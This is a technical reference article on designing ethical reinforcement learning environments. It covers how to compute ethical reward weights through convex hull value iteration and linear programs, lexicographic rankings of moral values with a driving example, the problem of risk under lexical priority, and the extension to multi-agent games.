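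Continuous choices such as speeds, distances and steering angles could easily produce a curved front. How much this matters depends on the size of the shortfall in ethical return, which we can bound. If no policy gains more than B in individual return over the ethical-optimal one, then a policy that is optimal for weight w loses at most B/w in ethical return, since otherwise the ethical-optimal policy would have the higher weighted sum. This holds whether or not the environment is finite. A designer can therefore make the shortfall as small as desired by raising w, but it may never reach zero. Few people would object to losing 1% of the available praise, but a 1% chance of hitting a pedestrian would take away what made the guarantee attractive.

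Finite environments have a milder form of the same problem. The theorem guarantees that a sufficient weight exists, but not that it is manageably small. If a policy gains 5 in individual return and loses 0.01 in ethical return, w must exceed 500. Even a nontrivial wrong can produce an ethical gap this small if it is unlikely or delayed. A shortcut with a 1% chance of one immediate norm violation, with a penalty of 1, has a gap of 0.01 if it forgoes no praise. With a discount factor of 0.7, a violation that is certain to occur thirteen steps later has about the same gap, because 0.7^13 is just under 0.01.

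### Optimal policies and learned policies

The theorem describes which policies are optimal in the ethical environment, not whether a given agent will find one or how it will behave until then. Rodríguez Soto therefore writes that, in an ethical environment, it is in the agent's best interest to learn ethical behaviour. The 2022 paper adds that the agent will learn this behaviour if its algorithm can find the optimal policy, and that the agent remains free to break norms and incurs penalties when it does.

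During training, the agent has to break the ethical norms, because Q-learning must keep trying actions such as throwing the garbage at somebody. This is harmless in a simulator, but it means that the guarantee does not protect people near the agent while it learns.

An agent may also stop short of the optimum, and if the weight is near the threshold, a small error is enough to leave it with an unethical policy. In the 2022 version of the civility game, the ethical policy has returns of (0.59, 0.24) and the regimented policy (1.43, 0.12), so the weight must exceed 7. At the researchers' suggested weight of 7.1, the weighted sums are 2.294 and 2.282, a difference of about half a percent. An agent following the regimented policy would get over 99% of the highest possible return with only half of the available praise. Q-learning did find the ethical policy in the experiment, and the returns settled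 in fewer than 1,500 episodes, but the grid is tiny and has little randomness.

Rare violations would make this much harder. If the shortcut has a gain of 5 and a 1% chance of a violation, and the weight is 501, just above the threshold, then avoiding the shortcut is better by only 0.01 per episode on average. But the penalty is 0 in most episodes and 501 in a few, so its standard deviation is about 50. An agent that simply averaged its results would need around 25 million episodes before the typical error of its estimate fell to the size of the difference. With a weight of 1,000, the difference is 5 and about 400 episodes would be enough. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient weight because they want to change the original environment as little as possible, but there is a good case for using a much larger weight when the agent learns from samples.

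Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, restates the existence theorem and offers some evidence of what happens when learning falls short. The paper applies a weighted sum to a Pac-Man game on a five-by-three grid with one ghost, where a norm forbids eating the ghost although doing so earns 200 points. After 9,000 training episodes, an ordinary Q-learning agent ate 0.851 ghosts per game over 1,000 test games. The agent with the weighted sum ate 0.142, which is still about one violation in every seven games.

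Too small a weight does not seem to explain the violations, since a second agent, which ranked the two objectives and used no weight, produced identical figures. A policy that did much better on the ethical objective was also available, without winning fewer games. When Neufeld added a program that blocked forbidden moves during the test games, the weighted agent ate only one ghost in 1,000 games, by accident, and its win rate rose from 82% to 86.3%. These figures suggest that both agents had stopped short of the optimum, although Neufeld describes them as having converged to the same optimal policy. The theorem does not apply to policies that fall short of the optimum.

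## Computing the smallest weight that works

The ethical weight has to exceed the largest ratio of individual gain to ethical loss among all less ethical policies. A designer cannot find that ratio by checking every policy, because even with only 100 states and four actions in each, there are 4^100 deterministic policies, or about 10^60.

In practice, an engineer usually guesses a weight, trains an agent, watches what it does and changes the weight until the behaviour seems acceptable. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls this a semi-blind process, because the engineer sees only the policies produced by the weights they tried. The effect of a weight is also hard to predict, since doubling the reward for something does not make an agent produce twice as much of it. One of the paper's examples is a wet clutch,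 which should engage both quickly and smoothly. One study combined the two aims into a single reward and got acceptable results, but a later study compared policies from several ways of combining them and found some that were better than the original.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues calculate the weight instead. They start from the convex hull, which contains only the policies that are optimal for some weight. The civility game has three of these, which are easy to compare once found, so most of the work is in finding them.

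### Convex hull value iteration

The group uses an algorithm that Barrett and Narayanan (2008), in *Learning All Optimal Policies with Multiple Criteria*, call convex hull value iteration. It extends value iteration, a standard way to solve a single-reward MDP whose transition probabilities are known. Like Q-learning, value iteration keeps a number Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action. It recalculates every number again and again with the rule

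Q(s, a) ← expected value of [r + γ · (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)]

where r is the reward and s′ is the next state. Each recalculation is a "backup", because it carries information from later states back to earlier ones.

With several rewards, there is no largest Q(s′, a′) until somebody chooses the weights. Barrett and Narayanan therefore keep a set of return vectors for each pair of state and action, instead of a number. The set has one vector for each way of continuing that could still be optimal. The rule becomes

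Q(s, a) ← expected value of [r + γ · (the hull of all the sets Q(s′, a′) put together)]

so the algorithm no longer picks a maximum, but removes the vectors that are optimal for no weight.

They illustrate the removal with guinea pigs in a maze. Each animal can eat from one of four stashes, which contain hay and carrot in the amounts (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.7, 0.4). An animal that cares mostly about hay should go to the first stash, one that cares mostly about carrot should go to the second, and one with mixed tastes should go to the third. No animal should go to the fourth. It has more hay than the third, but any animal that likes hay enough to prefer it to the third would do better at the first. The algorithm can therefore discard (0.7, 0.4) without knowing the animal's tastes.

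### One backup with numbers

The following example is invented. An agent walks to a street corner, which earns it (−1, 0), and the discount factor is 0.8. Around the corner it will find, with equal probability, a street with a bin or a street where a pedestrian is standing in the way. The sets of return vectors for the two streets currently contain:

| Street | Way of continuing | Return vector |
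|---|---|---|
| Bin | Ignores the bin | (10, 0) |
| Bin | Puts some of the garbage in the bin | (6, 0.5) |
| Bin | Puts all of it in the bin | (4, 2) |
| Pedestrian | Pushes past | (8, −2) |
| Pedestrian | Waits | (6, 0) |

The algorithm first prunes each street's set. Putting some of the garbage in the bin beats ignoring the bin only if w is above 8, but putting all of it there is the best option whenever w is above 3. The vector (6, 0.5) is therefore never optimal, and the algorithm removes it.

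It then multiplies the remaining vectors by the discount factor times the probability of reaching the street, or 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. This gives (4, 0) and (1.6, 0.8) for the bin street, and (3.2, −0.8) and (2.4, 0) for the pedestrian street.

The agent will see which street it is in before it has to decide, so it can combine any plan for one street with any plan for the other. The algorithm adds up every such pair and then adds the reward of (−1, 0):

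| In the bin street | In the pedestrian street | Return vector |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the bin | Pushes past | (6.2, −0.8) |
| Ignores the bin | Waits | (5.4, 0) |
| Uses the bin | Pushes past | (3.8, 0) |
| Uses the bin | Waits | (3, 0.8) |

Finally, it prunes the new set, removing (3.8, 0) because (5.4, 0) has the same ethical return and a higher individual return. The removed vector comes from using the bin but pushing past the pedestrian. No weight makes this combination optimal, because waiting is worthwhile for any w above 1, and using the bin only for w above 3.

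The three remaining vectors are the new set for walking to the corner. The algorithm does the same for every other state-action pair, then repeats the round until the sets stop changing.

We can check the result against ordinary value iteration. With w = 2, the best of the three vectors is (5.4, 0), which scores 5.4. An ordinary agent with the reward R0 + 2·Re would ignore the bin, worth 10, and wait for the pedestrian, worth 6, which gives −1 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 5.4. Barrett and Narayanan prove that the two calculations agree for every weight and after every backup. They agree because the plans for different streets are independent, so the best total comes from choosing the best plan for each street. Their algorithm therefore needs no more rounds than ordinary value iteration, although each round takes longer.

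Their basic version also keeps vectors that are optimal only for negative weights, such as (3.8, 0) in the example. They point out that anyone who knows something about the weights can compute just the relevant part of the hull. The Barcelona group does this by considering only weights of the form (1, w) with w above 0.

### From the hull to the weight

Once the hull is known, the embedding algorithm has three steps:

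1. Compute the part of the convex hull that belongs to positive ethical weights.
2. Take the vector with the highest ethical return, which is the ethical-optimal one, and the vector with the next highest, which the group calls the second-best vector.
3. Find the weights for which the ethical-optimal vector has the higher weighted sum.

In the 2022 version of the civility game, the hull consists of these policies:

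| Policy | V0 | Ve | Optimal for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical | 4.67 | −0.5 | from 0 to about 5.2 |
| Regimented | 1.43 | 0.12 | from about 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The numbers differ from those in the 2021 conference paper because the ethical rewards are a tenth of the size and the other agent now has a 50% chance of standing still at the start. The unethical policy gets −0.5 because it throws the garbage immediately, which has a 50% chance of incurring a penalty of 1. The ethical policy's 0.24 is 0.7^4, the discounted bonus for putting the garbage in the bin on the fifth step.

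The regimented policy now sometimes uses the bin. Its returns are exactly halfway between the ethical policy's (0.59, 0.24) and (2.27, 0), which an agent earns by reaching its goal on the fifth step without using the bin. This is probably because in one of the two cases the agent has to lose a step to avoid hurting anybody, and the trip to the bin then causes no further delay.

The second-best vector is the regimented policy's, so the inequality to solve is

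0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w

which gives 0.12w > 0.84, and therefore w > 7. At exactly 7 the two policies tie at 2.27, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues add 0.1 and use 7.1.

The other switch, from the unethical to the regimented policy, happens where 4.67 − 0.5w = 1.43 + 0.12w, which gives w = 3.24/0.62, or about 5.2. The algorithm does not need this number, but the designer may find it useful. For example, a weight of 6 stops the agent from throwing garbage at people but not from skipping the bin when it is in a hurry.

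Hayes and colleagues would let the people affected choose from a table like this, because they think engineers should not settle such trade-offs alone. The Barcelona algorithm leaves no choice, because only the last row meets the definition of an ethical-optimal policy.

To check the calculation, the researchers trained an agent with Q-learning in the resulting ethical environment for 5,000 iterations, with a learning rate of 0.8 and a discount factor of 0.7. The agent mostly took the action that currently looked best and occasionally a random one. It learned the ethical policy before the 1,500th episode.

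This part of the paper prints a weight of 0.71 and a final ethical return of 2.4, but its own derivation gives 7.1 and 0.24. The printed figures match Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' 2021 workshop paper, in which the ethical rewards were ten times as large. With the smaller rewards, a weight of 0.71 would give the unethical policy the highest sum, at 4.3 compared with 0.8 for the ethical one.

The algorithm also returns a weight when no ethical policy exists, so the designer has to check for one beforehand.

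### Why two vectors are enough

The 2021 conference paper compares the ethical-optimal vector with every other vector on the hull. A workshop paper from the same year proves that comparing it with the second-best vector is enough. The proof is short and omits a step, but that step is easy to supply.

Suppose the ethical policy beats the regimented one at some weight w. The regimented policy is on the hull, so it is optimal at some weight, where it beats the unethical policy. That weight must be lower than w, because the ethical policy beats the regimented one at w and at every higher weight. Raising the weight to w favors the regimented policy over the unethical one, since its ethical return is higher. So at w the regimented policy still beats the unethical one, and the ethical policy beats both. The same reasoning works for a hull with any number of vectors, as long as there are only two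 objectives.

Each step up the hull requires the agent to give up more individual return per unit of ethical return gained. In the civility game, moving from the unethical to the regimented policy means giving up 5.2 units of individual return per unit of ethical return, and moving from there to the ethical policy means giving up 7. An agent that weights ethical return heavily enough to take the last step will therefore take all the earlier ones too.

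This argument depends on the pruning. Among the five policies in the first table of this reference, the half-measure has the second highest ethical return, but a weight of 0.44 is enough to rule it out. The correct threshold is 0.7, so an agent trained with a weight of 0.5 would still learn the regimented policy. The half-measure is not on the hull, so the algorithm never uses it to compute the weight.

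With three or more objectives, the hull is a surface on which the top vector can have several neighbours, so one comparison is no longer enough.

### Why the inequality must hold in every state

A policy's returns depend on the agent's starting state, and so does the amount of other return the agent gives up for each unit of ethical return. The inequality therefore has to hold in every state, so the designer needs a weight above the largest of the resulting thresholds.

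In the civility game, using the bin delays the agent by at most one step compared with the regimented policy. Suppose the agent could also start from a position where it would reach its goal on the fifth step if it ignored the bin and on the eighth if it used it. If the garbage still went into the bin on the fifth step, the return vectors would be (2.27, 0) for ignoring the bin and (−1.41, 0.24) for using it, and w would have to exceed 3.68/0.24, or about 15.3. With a weight of 7.1, the agent would learn to use the bin from the original starting point and to ignore it from the new one.

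Checking all the states adds little work, because convex hull value iteration has already computed a set of vectors for each one. The designer has to solve at most one inequality per state, and none in states where the hull has a single vector, such as those in which the agent has already passed the garbage.

The workshop paper counts inequalities only for the agent's possible starting states, which is enough if the agent follows an optimal policy from there.

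### Why anyone would want a small weight

Any weight above the threshold gives the same optimal policies, so a designer could skip the calculation and use a very large weight. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues avoid this because they want to leave the original environment as unchanged as possible. In their 2023 workshop paper, they also assume that ethical rewards cost the designer something. Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) repeat this reason in *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments*. They add that a large weight can hinder or even prevent agents from learning their own task, which they also found in experiments.

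The argument from cost is convincing only if the rewards are real payments, which they are not in a simulator. Even when rewards are payments, only the bonuses cost anything once the agent has learned the ethical policy, because it then never incurs a penalty. In the civility game, the expected discounted bonus is 0.24w, which is 1.7 for a weight of 7.1 and 24 for a weight of 100. If the ethical reward consisted only of penalties, the designer could raise the weight by any amount without paying a compliant agent more.

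The argument from learning is a stronger reason to keep the weight small. The dawdler, which uses the bin and then wastes a step, has returns of (−0.59, 0.24) in this version of the game. With a weight of 7.1, the ethical policy scores 2.29 and the dawdler 1.11, so dawdling loses about half of the total. With a weight of 1,000, they score 240.59 and 239.41, and the same difference of 1.18 is only 0.5% of the total. A table of exact values would still show the difference, but a neural network whose estimates are off by 1% could easily miss it, and the agent would then use the bin and waste steps afterwards.

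However, an imprecise learner may skip the bin if the weight is just above the threshold. The ethical policy's lead over the regimented one is 0.12w − 0.84, which grows from 0.012 at a weight of 7.1 to 1.18 at a weight of about 17. At the higher weight, skipping the bin and dawdling reduce the agent's return by the same amount. A designer who expects imperfect learning should probably choose a weight near 17 and treat 7 as a lower limit. The calculation is still useful because it shows whether a weight like 17 is well above the threshold or far below it.

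### How much computation the hull takes

The running time of convex hull value iteration depends mainly on the number of vectors in each set. If two sets have n vectors each, adding every pair produces n² sums. Barrett and Narayanan estimate that in general a backup takes about n^(2⌊d/2⌋) times as long as in ordinary reinforcement learning, where d is the number of rewards and ⌊d/2⌋ is half of d, rounded down. The extra time therefore grows exponentially with the number of rewards.

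There are faster methods for two or three rewards. In the street corner example, we do not need to form all four pairs. We can start with the least ethical plan in both streets, which gives (6.2, −0.8), and first make the ethical improvement that loses the least individual return per unit of ethical return gained. Waiting for the pedestrian loses 1 unit per unit gained and leads to (5.4, 0). Using the bin loses 3 units per unit gained and leads to (3, 0.8). This produces exactly the three vectors that survived the pruning. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues put the extra computation their method requires at a factor of n·log n, where n is the number of policies in the hull.

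In the worst case, every deterministic policy is on the hull and the method is no better than listing them all. The hull is often much smaller. Barrett and Narayanan tested the method on a game with three rewards, in which an agent collects two resources on a grid and risks a 10% chance of attack on each of two squares. Only six policies were optimal for some choice of non-negative weights. But the sets the algorithm keeps can be larger while it is running than at the end.

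The number of states is a more serious limit. A state of the civility game consists of three positions, so a ten-by-ten grid would have up to a million states (100³). This is about the largest number the group has handled with the exact approach. In the 2023 workshop paper, a version for several moral values handled up to seven objectives and almost a million states in less than five hours. The computation required grew exponentially with the number of values.

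The algorithm also needs the transition probabilities, so the designer has to know how the environment works even if the agent does not. Barrett and Narayanan suggest that the same set operations could be part of an algorithm that learns from experience. That algorithm would have to be off-policy (able to learn about one policy while following another) because it would learn about many policies at once.

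### Finding the hull with ordinary solvers

Another method, optimistic linear support, does not need sets of vectors. Any fixed weight turns a multi-objective MDP into an ordinary one, which a standard algorithm can solve. The difficulty is choosing which weights to try. Trying evenly spaced weights wastes computation on weights that share the same optimal policy and can miss policies that are optimal only in a narrow range of weights. In the civility game, for example, weights of 0, 5, 10 and 15 would miss the regimented policy.

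Optimistic linear support works out from each result where to look next. In the civility game it would go as follows:

1. Solve the game for the individual reward alone. This gives the unethical policy, (4.67, −0.5).
2. Solve it with ethics first and the task second. This gives the ethical policy, (0.59, 0.24).
3. Calculate the weight at which these two policies tie. This is 4.08/0.74, or about 5.51, where both score 1.91. If some other policy is optimal anywhere, it must beat them here, because this is where the better of the two is weakest.
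4. Solve the game for a weight of 5.51. The regimented policy scores 2.09, so it joins the set.
5. Calculate where the regimented policy ties with each of its neighbours, at about 5.23 and at 7, and solve the game for both weights. Neither run finds anything better, so the set is complete.

This takes five runs of an ordinary solver. In general, with two objectives and n vectors, n runs each find a vector and n − 1 runs each confirm that no other vector lies between two neighbours. The method is "optimistic" because, when several ties remain, it first examines the one where the results so far leave room for the largest improvement. Stopping early then misses as little as possible.

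The outcome is a convex coverage set, which *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features* (2022) defines as a set that contains an optimal policy for every choice of weights. It can be smaller than the hull, since one policy is enough where several tie. Roijers and colleagues note that the literature usually ignores this distinction. The distinction doesn't affect the ethical weight either, because any vector left out of the coverage set lies on the straight line between two vectors in it, so the amount of other return given up per unit of ethical return is the same.

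A designer who needs the ethical weight for only one starting state can stop even sooner. The designer keeps the ethical-optimal vector, finds the weight at which it ties with the best alternative so far, and solves the game at that weight. If the solution is better, it replaces the alternative and the process repeats. In the civility game, the alternative is first the unethical policy and then the regimented one, and the search ends at a weight of 7 without examining the tie at 5.23.

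Roijers and colleagues anticipated the objection that running single-objective methods repeatedly makes multi-objective methods unnecessary. They reply that a procedure guaranteed to find the whole coverage set this way would essentially be a multi-objective method that uses single-objective solvers as subroutines.

In practice, the designer benefits from any improvement in ordinary solvers. But the result is exact only if every run finds a true optimum. If a solver failed to find the regimented policy at a weight of 5.51, the search would end there, and an agent trained with a weight of 5.6 would not learn to use the bin every time. Exact solutions are infeasible to compute in large environments. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues study one with more than 10^64 states, so they search for a sufficient weight by trial instead.

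## Ranking several moral values

The ethical reward in the civility game represents a single moral value. Most people hold several values, and these can conflict. For example, a car that takes a bumpy side road to avoid a crowd is safe but uncomfortable. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues extend the ethical embedding to such cases in a 2026 article that develops a 2023 workshop paper. The designer ranks the values, and the method computes a weight for each.

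### Value systems

A value system is a set of moral values with a total order, so of any two values, one ranks above the other. The agent's own task is included in the order as a value called achievement. The name comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values, where it means competence and personal success. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues hold that the end doesn't justify the means, so achievement cannot come first, but it doesn't have to come last. For example, a designer may rank safety above achievement and achievement above comfort.

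Each value has its own reward, which is positive for praiseworthy actions, negative for blameworthy ones and zero for the rest. Leaving the garbage on a doorstep therefore has a negative reward, whereas its reward was 0 in the group's 2022 version.

The definition of ethical behaviour also changes. In some environments, no policy satisfies the 2022 definition. The new definition requires only that the policy be lexicographically optimal under the ranking, and every finite MDP has such a policy.

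Ranking values resolves the case of the bin on the lawn. The designer can treat staying off the lawn and tidiness as separate values and rank tidiness lower. Staying off the lawn then has returns of (0, 0) and stepping onto it has returns of (−1, 2), so the ranking selects the first option, as most people would. However, a lexicographically optimal policy may still violate norms. If every available policy breaks one, the optimal policy only keeps the expected penalty as low as possible. The designer has to check the policy's returns to see whether it violates any norms.

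### An example with three values

The 2023 paper illustrates the definition with one state, four actions and three values. The third value ranks highest, followed by the first and then the second. The table lists the actions from best to worst, with their weighted sums for three sets of weights. The first two sets come from the paper, and the third is added for comparison.

| Rewards | Weights (10, 1, 100) | Weights (3, 1, 4) | Weights (1, 1, 1) |
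|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3, 8) | 843 | 47 | 15 |
| (1, −2, 8) | 808 | 33 | 7 |
| (5, 3, 2) | 253 | 26 | 10 |
| (5, 4, −1) | −46 | 15 | 8 |

The first two actions tie at 8 on the top value, and (4, 3, 8) scores higher on the next. All three sets of weights give that action the highest sum. So would (0.1, 1, 0.2), even though it gives the lowest-ranked value the largest weight. The weights only have to be large enough to outweigh whatever the agent could gain by choosing another available action, so they don't measure how important the values are.

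With equal weights, the right action comes first but the second-best action comes last. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider this kind of error important. A learner in a complex environment such as robotics will rarely find the global optimum, so they want the reward to rank suboptimal policies correctly too. They prove that, except in degenerate cases, no single reward can do this for a lexicographic order over all policies. Randomised policies cause the problem. For the deterministic policies of a finite MDP, some set of weights always reproduces the whole ranking, as (3, 1, 4) does here.

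### The proof for any number of values

For any ranking of the objectives in a finite MDP, there are positive weights for which every optimal policy is lexicographically optimal. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove this theorem by induction, starting from the result for two objectives. With three objectives, they find weights for the lower two and use them to combine those two into a single reward. They then apply the two-objective result to the top objective and the combined reward, giving the top objective a large enough weight. The same step extends the proof from three objectives to four, and so on.

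The printed proof has a gap. It assumes only that the merged reward puts the right policy first among all policies. But the merged reward also has to decide between policies that tie on the top objective, and its own favourite may not be among them. Suppose that the objectives are A, B and C, that C ranks first, then B, then A, and that three policies have these returns:

| Policy | A | B | C | A + 0.6B | A + 6B | A + 6B + 50C |
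|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5.6 | 11 | 61 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | 12 | 62 |

Policy 3 is the right choice, because it ties with policy 2 on C and beats it on B. When only A and B are considered, the merged reward with a weight of 0.6 on B correctly ranks policy 1 first, so the assumption holds. A large weight on C then eliminates policy 1, and the merged reward wrongly ranks policy 2 above policy 3.

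The fix is to require the merged reward to order every pair of deterministic policies correctly. Policy 2 gains 5 on A and loses 1 on B compared with policy 3, so the weight on B must exceed 5. With a weight of 6, the merged returns of policies 1, 2 and 3 are 60, 11 and 12. The weight on C must then exceed 49, which is the gap between policies 1 and 2. A weight of 50 puts all three policies in the right order.

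The general argument works the same way. If two policies differ on the top objective, the weight on that objective must exceed the better policy's loss on the merged reward divided by its gain on the top objective. As with two objectives, this ratio has a maximum because the MDP is finite. Policies that tie on the top objective keep their order under the merged reward. The earlier argument about randomised policies also applies here.

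These weights work like the places in a decimal number, where a larger hundreds digit outweighs any difference in the tens and units, so they can grow very quickly. If the largest difference between policies on each objective is 100 times the smallest, the seventh weight may have to be about a trillion times the first. This is the worst case for reproducing the whole ranking. A designer who only needs the right policy to rank first can often use much smaller weights.

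### Computing the weights

As with two objectives, the algorithm first computes the part of the convex hull that belongs to positive weights. It then sorts the return vectors by the ranking and takes the first, V\*. The last step is different, because a comparison with the second-best vector is no longer enough. To compare V\* with every other vector on the hull, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use a linear program, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints. The unknowns are the weights w:

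minimise w · V\*

subject to w · V\* ≥ w · V + ε for every other vector V on the hull,

with every weight positive and the weight on achievement equal to 1.

Here w · V is the weighted sum of the returns in V, and ε is a small positive number that rules out ties. If the agent can start in several states, the first constraint applies to each of them.

The aim is again to find the smallest sufficient weights, but the program as printed doesn't always find them. If V\* is (6, 0, 0), with achievement listed first, the quantity to minimise, w · V\*, is 6 for any weights on the other two values. If some harm is unavoidable and V\* therefore has a negative return on the top value, the program has no minimum, because increasing that value's weight always reduces w · V\* and never violates a constraint. Minimising the sum of the weights, with a small lower limit on each, would avoid both problems.

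### The car

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues test the method on a small grid where a car drives to its destination past two pedestrians and some bumpy areas. At each step, the car can move up, left or right by one or two cells, or stand still. The pedestrians walk counter-clockwise, choose at random between two crosswalks and sometimes stop for a step, so their positions aren't fully predictable. For the achievement objective, the car receives a reward of 14 for arriving and −1 for every other step. Hitting a pedestrian gives a reward of −10 on safety, and driving over a bump gives −10 on comfort.

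The 2023 paper ranks safety first, then comfort, then achievement. The hull contains 14 policies, and the lexicographically optimal one has returns of 6 for achievement and 0 for both comfort and safety. The policy that is best for achievement alone returns 10 for achievement, but −20 and −7.5 for the other two values. If the returns are undiscounted, as the paper's definition suggests, driving ethically delays the car by four steps on average. The linear program gave weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.55, and a Q-learning agent trained with them learned the right policy.

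In the 2026 article, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report that the car's behaviour depends on how the values are ordered. The 2023 figures indicate that only moving achievement up to second place can change the result. Swapping safety and comfort at the top makes no difference, because one policy earns 0 on both, the maximum for each. With safety first and comfort last, the car can drive over bumps to save time. With comfort first and safety last, it avoids the bumps but runs people over if that is faster. The rule that achievement may not come first allows this second ranking, since it only requires some value to rank above achievement.

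The final reward also preserves little of the ranking. The paper is inconsistent about the order of the two values in its return vectors, but if the weights follow the order in which it lists its rewards, comfort has a weight of 0.75 and safety 0.55, so a bump reduces the car's reward by 7.5 and a collision by only 5.5. The optimal policy avoids both, so this has no effect on a car that starts where the designer expects. But the program checks only the starting states, so a car that ended up in another state, where it had to hit either a bump or a pedestrian, could hit the pedestrian.

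Even with the two weights swapped, a collision would reduce the reward by 7.5. If a new road saved eight steps but led to one collision, the car would learn to take it. The weights guarantee the ranking only for the policies available when the designer computed them, so any change to the streets requires a new calculation.

### The cost of adding values

To measure computing time, the researchers used WalkRoom, a generated grid with one dimension for each value, in which every move along a dimension incurs a penalty on its value. They tried two to nine values and two to nine cells per dimension, with ten runs of each combination. Of the 64 combinations, 32 took at most ten seconds and 13 took more than ten hours. These are the average times for the convex hull with seven cells per dimension:

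| Values | States | Time | Time per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 5.8 seconds | 2.4 ms |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds | 2.9 ms |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes | 5.9 ms |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours | 21 ms |

The exponential growth in time that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report is partly due to the size of the grid, which becomes seven times larger with each new value. From four values to seven, the time grew about 3,000-fold, because the number of states grew 343-fold and the time per state about ninefold. Adding values to an environment of fixed size might therefore increase the time much less, although the time per state was also rising faster with each value.

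Sorting the vectors and solving the linear program together took about a hundredth of a second, even with seven values. The hull doesn't depend on the ranking, so a designer who changes the ranking has to repeat only these two steps. Seven values allow 4,320 rankings in which achievement doesn't come first. After one long calculation of the hull, the designer could compare the resulting policies for all of them in about a minute. This would show whether a disagreement about the ranking changes what the agent does.

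### Whether values should have a strict ranking

In a lexicographic order, the smallest gain on a higher value outweighs any gain on a lower one. The main practical argument for this is that people can rank safety above punctuality without deciding how many minutes of delay are as bad as a broken leg. Some harms also seem too serious for any amount of a lesser harm to outweigh. The standard example is that killing one innocent person is worse than giving any number of people a mild headache, a claim that Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* discusses without endorsing.

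Shakerinava and colleagues turn this kind of priority into an axiom called Safety First, under which any chance of a critically unsafe outcome makes an option worse than every safe one. An agent that satisfies it, along with the usual axioms for choices between safe options, first maximises the probability of staying safe and then its expected reward given safety. Such an agent always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. This isn't true of an agent that maximises reward subject to a limit on risk, which may have to randomise its actions. But Shakerinava and colleagues say that a strict order is appropriate only where objectives can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice.

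Risk is the main difficulty. Suppose a ten-minute route has a one-in-ten-million chance of a collision and a three-hour route has a chance of 0.9 in ten million. A car that ranks safety first must take the three-hour route, and it must never leave if it can stay parked at no risk. The car on the grid avoided this problem only because it could reach its destination with no risk.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that lexical priority has no attractive way to handle risk. If the priority applies to any risk at all, it becomes absurdly demanding. A court that must never punish an innocent person could then never punish anyone. If the priority applies only to certain harm, it almost never applies. A threshold between the two leads to a paradox. If the limit is one in a million and each of two errands has a risk of 0.9 in a million, a car may run either errand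 but not both, because their combined risk exceeds the limit.

Smith, following Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), defends a version in which agents may ignore sufficiently small risks. In one of Smith's examples, a doctor must choose between three drugs that all cure a fatal disease but kill the patient with probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001. If death had an infinite penalty, all three drugs would be equally bad. With a ranked list of returns or a finite weight, the probabilities still matter, so the third drug is best. Ignoring small risks would let the car leave its parking space. Some algorithms that learn directly from a ranking have a similar tolerance, as in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). To avoid the problems with probability thresholds, Smith would decide which risks to ignore by how abnormal the outcome is rather than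 how improbable. It is unclear how a designer would write that into a reward.

A strict ranking can also make the lower values irrelevant, because they count only when policies tie exactly on the higher ones. Ties are common when the higher value consists of penalties that many policies avoid completely, as on the car's grid. They are rare when it includes a bonus that shrinks with time, because putting the garbage in the bin one step sooner then outweighs any gain on a lower value. A designer who wants the lower values to matter should therefore write the higher ones as prohibitions where possible.

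Finally, a total order can't express that two values are equally important. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues mention bioethics, where the main principles are autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Ethicists treat these as equally important at first sight and prioritise some depending on the situation, whereas a value system keeps the same order in every situation.

Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025) take a different approach in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which deals with rules of conduct for organisations such as fire departments. They say it is difficult to define a function that correctly combines several values. They compute the whole Pareto front and let the organisation's decision-makers choose from it. The decision-makers can then choose compromises that no ranking would select, some of which, like the half-measure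 in the civility game, no weighted sum would select either.

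## Environments in which many agents learn to act ethically

In the 2022 version of the civility game, only one of the two agents learns. If both learn, each agent's environment changes whenever the other changes its policy, so an ethical weight that is large enough at first may later be too small. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) uses ideas from game theory to extend the ethical embedding to this case.

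### Games with several learners

A Markov game is an MDP with more than one agent. At each step, every agent chooses an action, the next state depends on all the actions, and each agent receives its own reward. A joint policy consists of one policy for each agent.

An agent's expected return now depends on what the others do, so its policy can be optimal only relative to theirs. If the others keep their policies fixed, they are part of the environment, and the agent faces an ordinary MDP. An optimal policy in that MDP is a best response to the others' policies. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, so no agent can gain by changing its policy alone.

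The Stag Hunt is a simple example with a single decision. With the payoffs in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), two hunters receive 4 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, that hunter receives 0 and the other 3. Each hunter does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria, but mutual defection is much worse for both players.

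A dominant policy is a best response to everything the other agents might do. The Stag Hunt has no dominant policy. If every agent follows a dominant policy, their joint policy is a dominant equilibrium, which is always also a Nash equilibrium.

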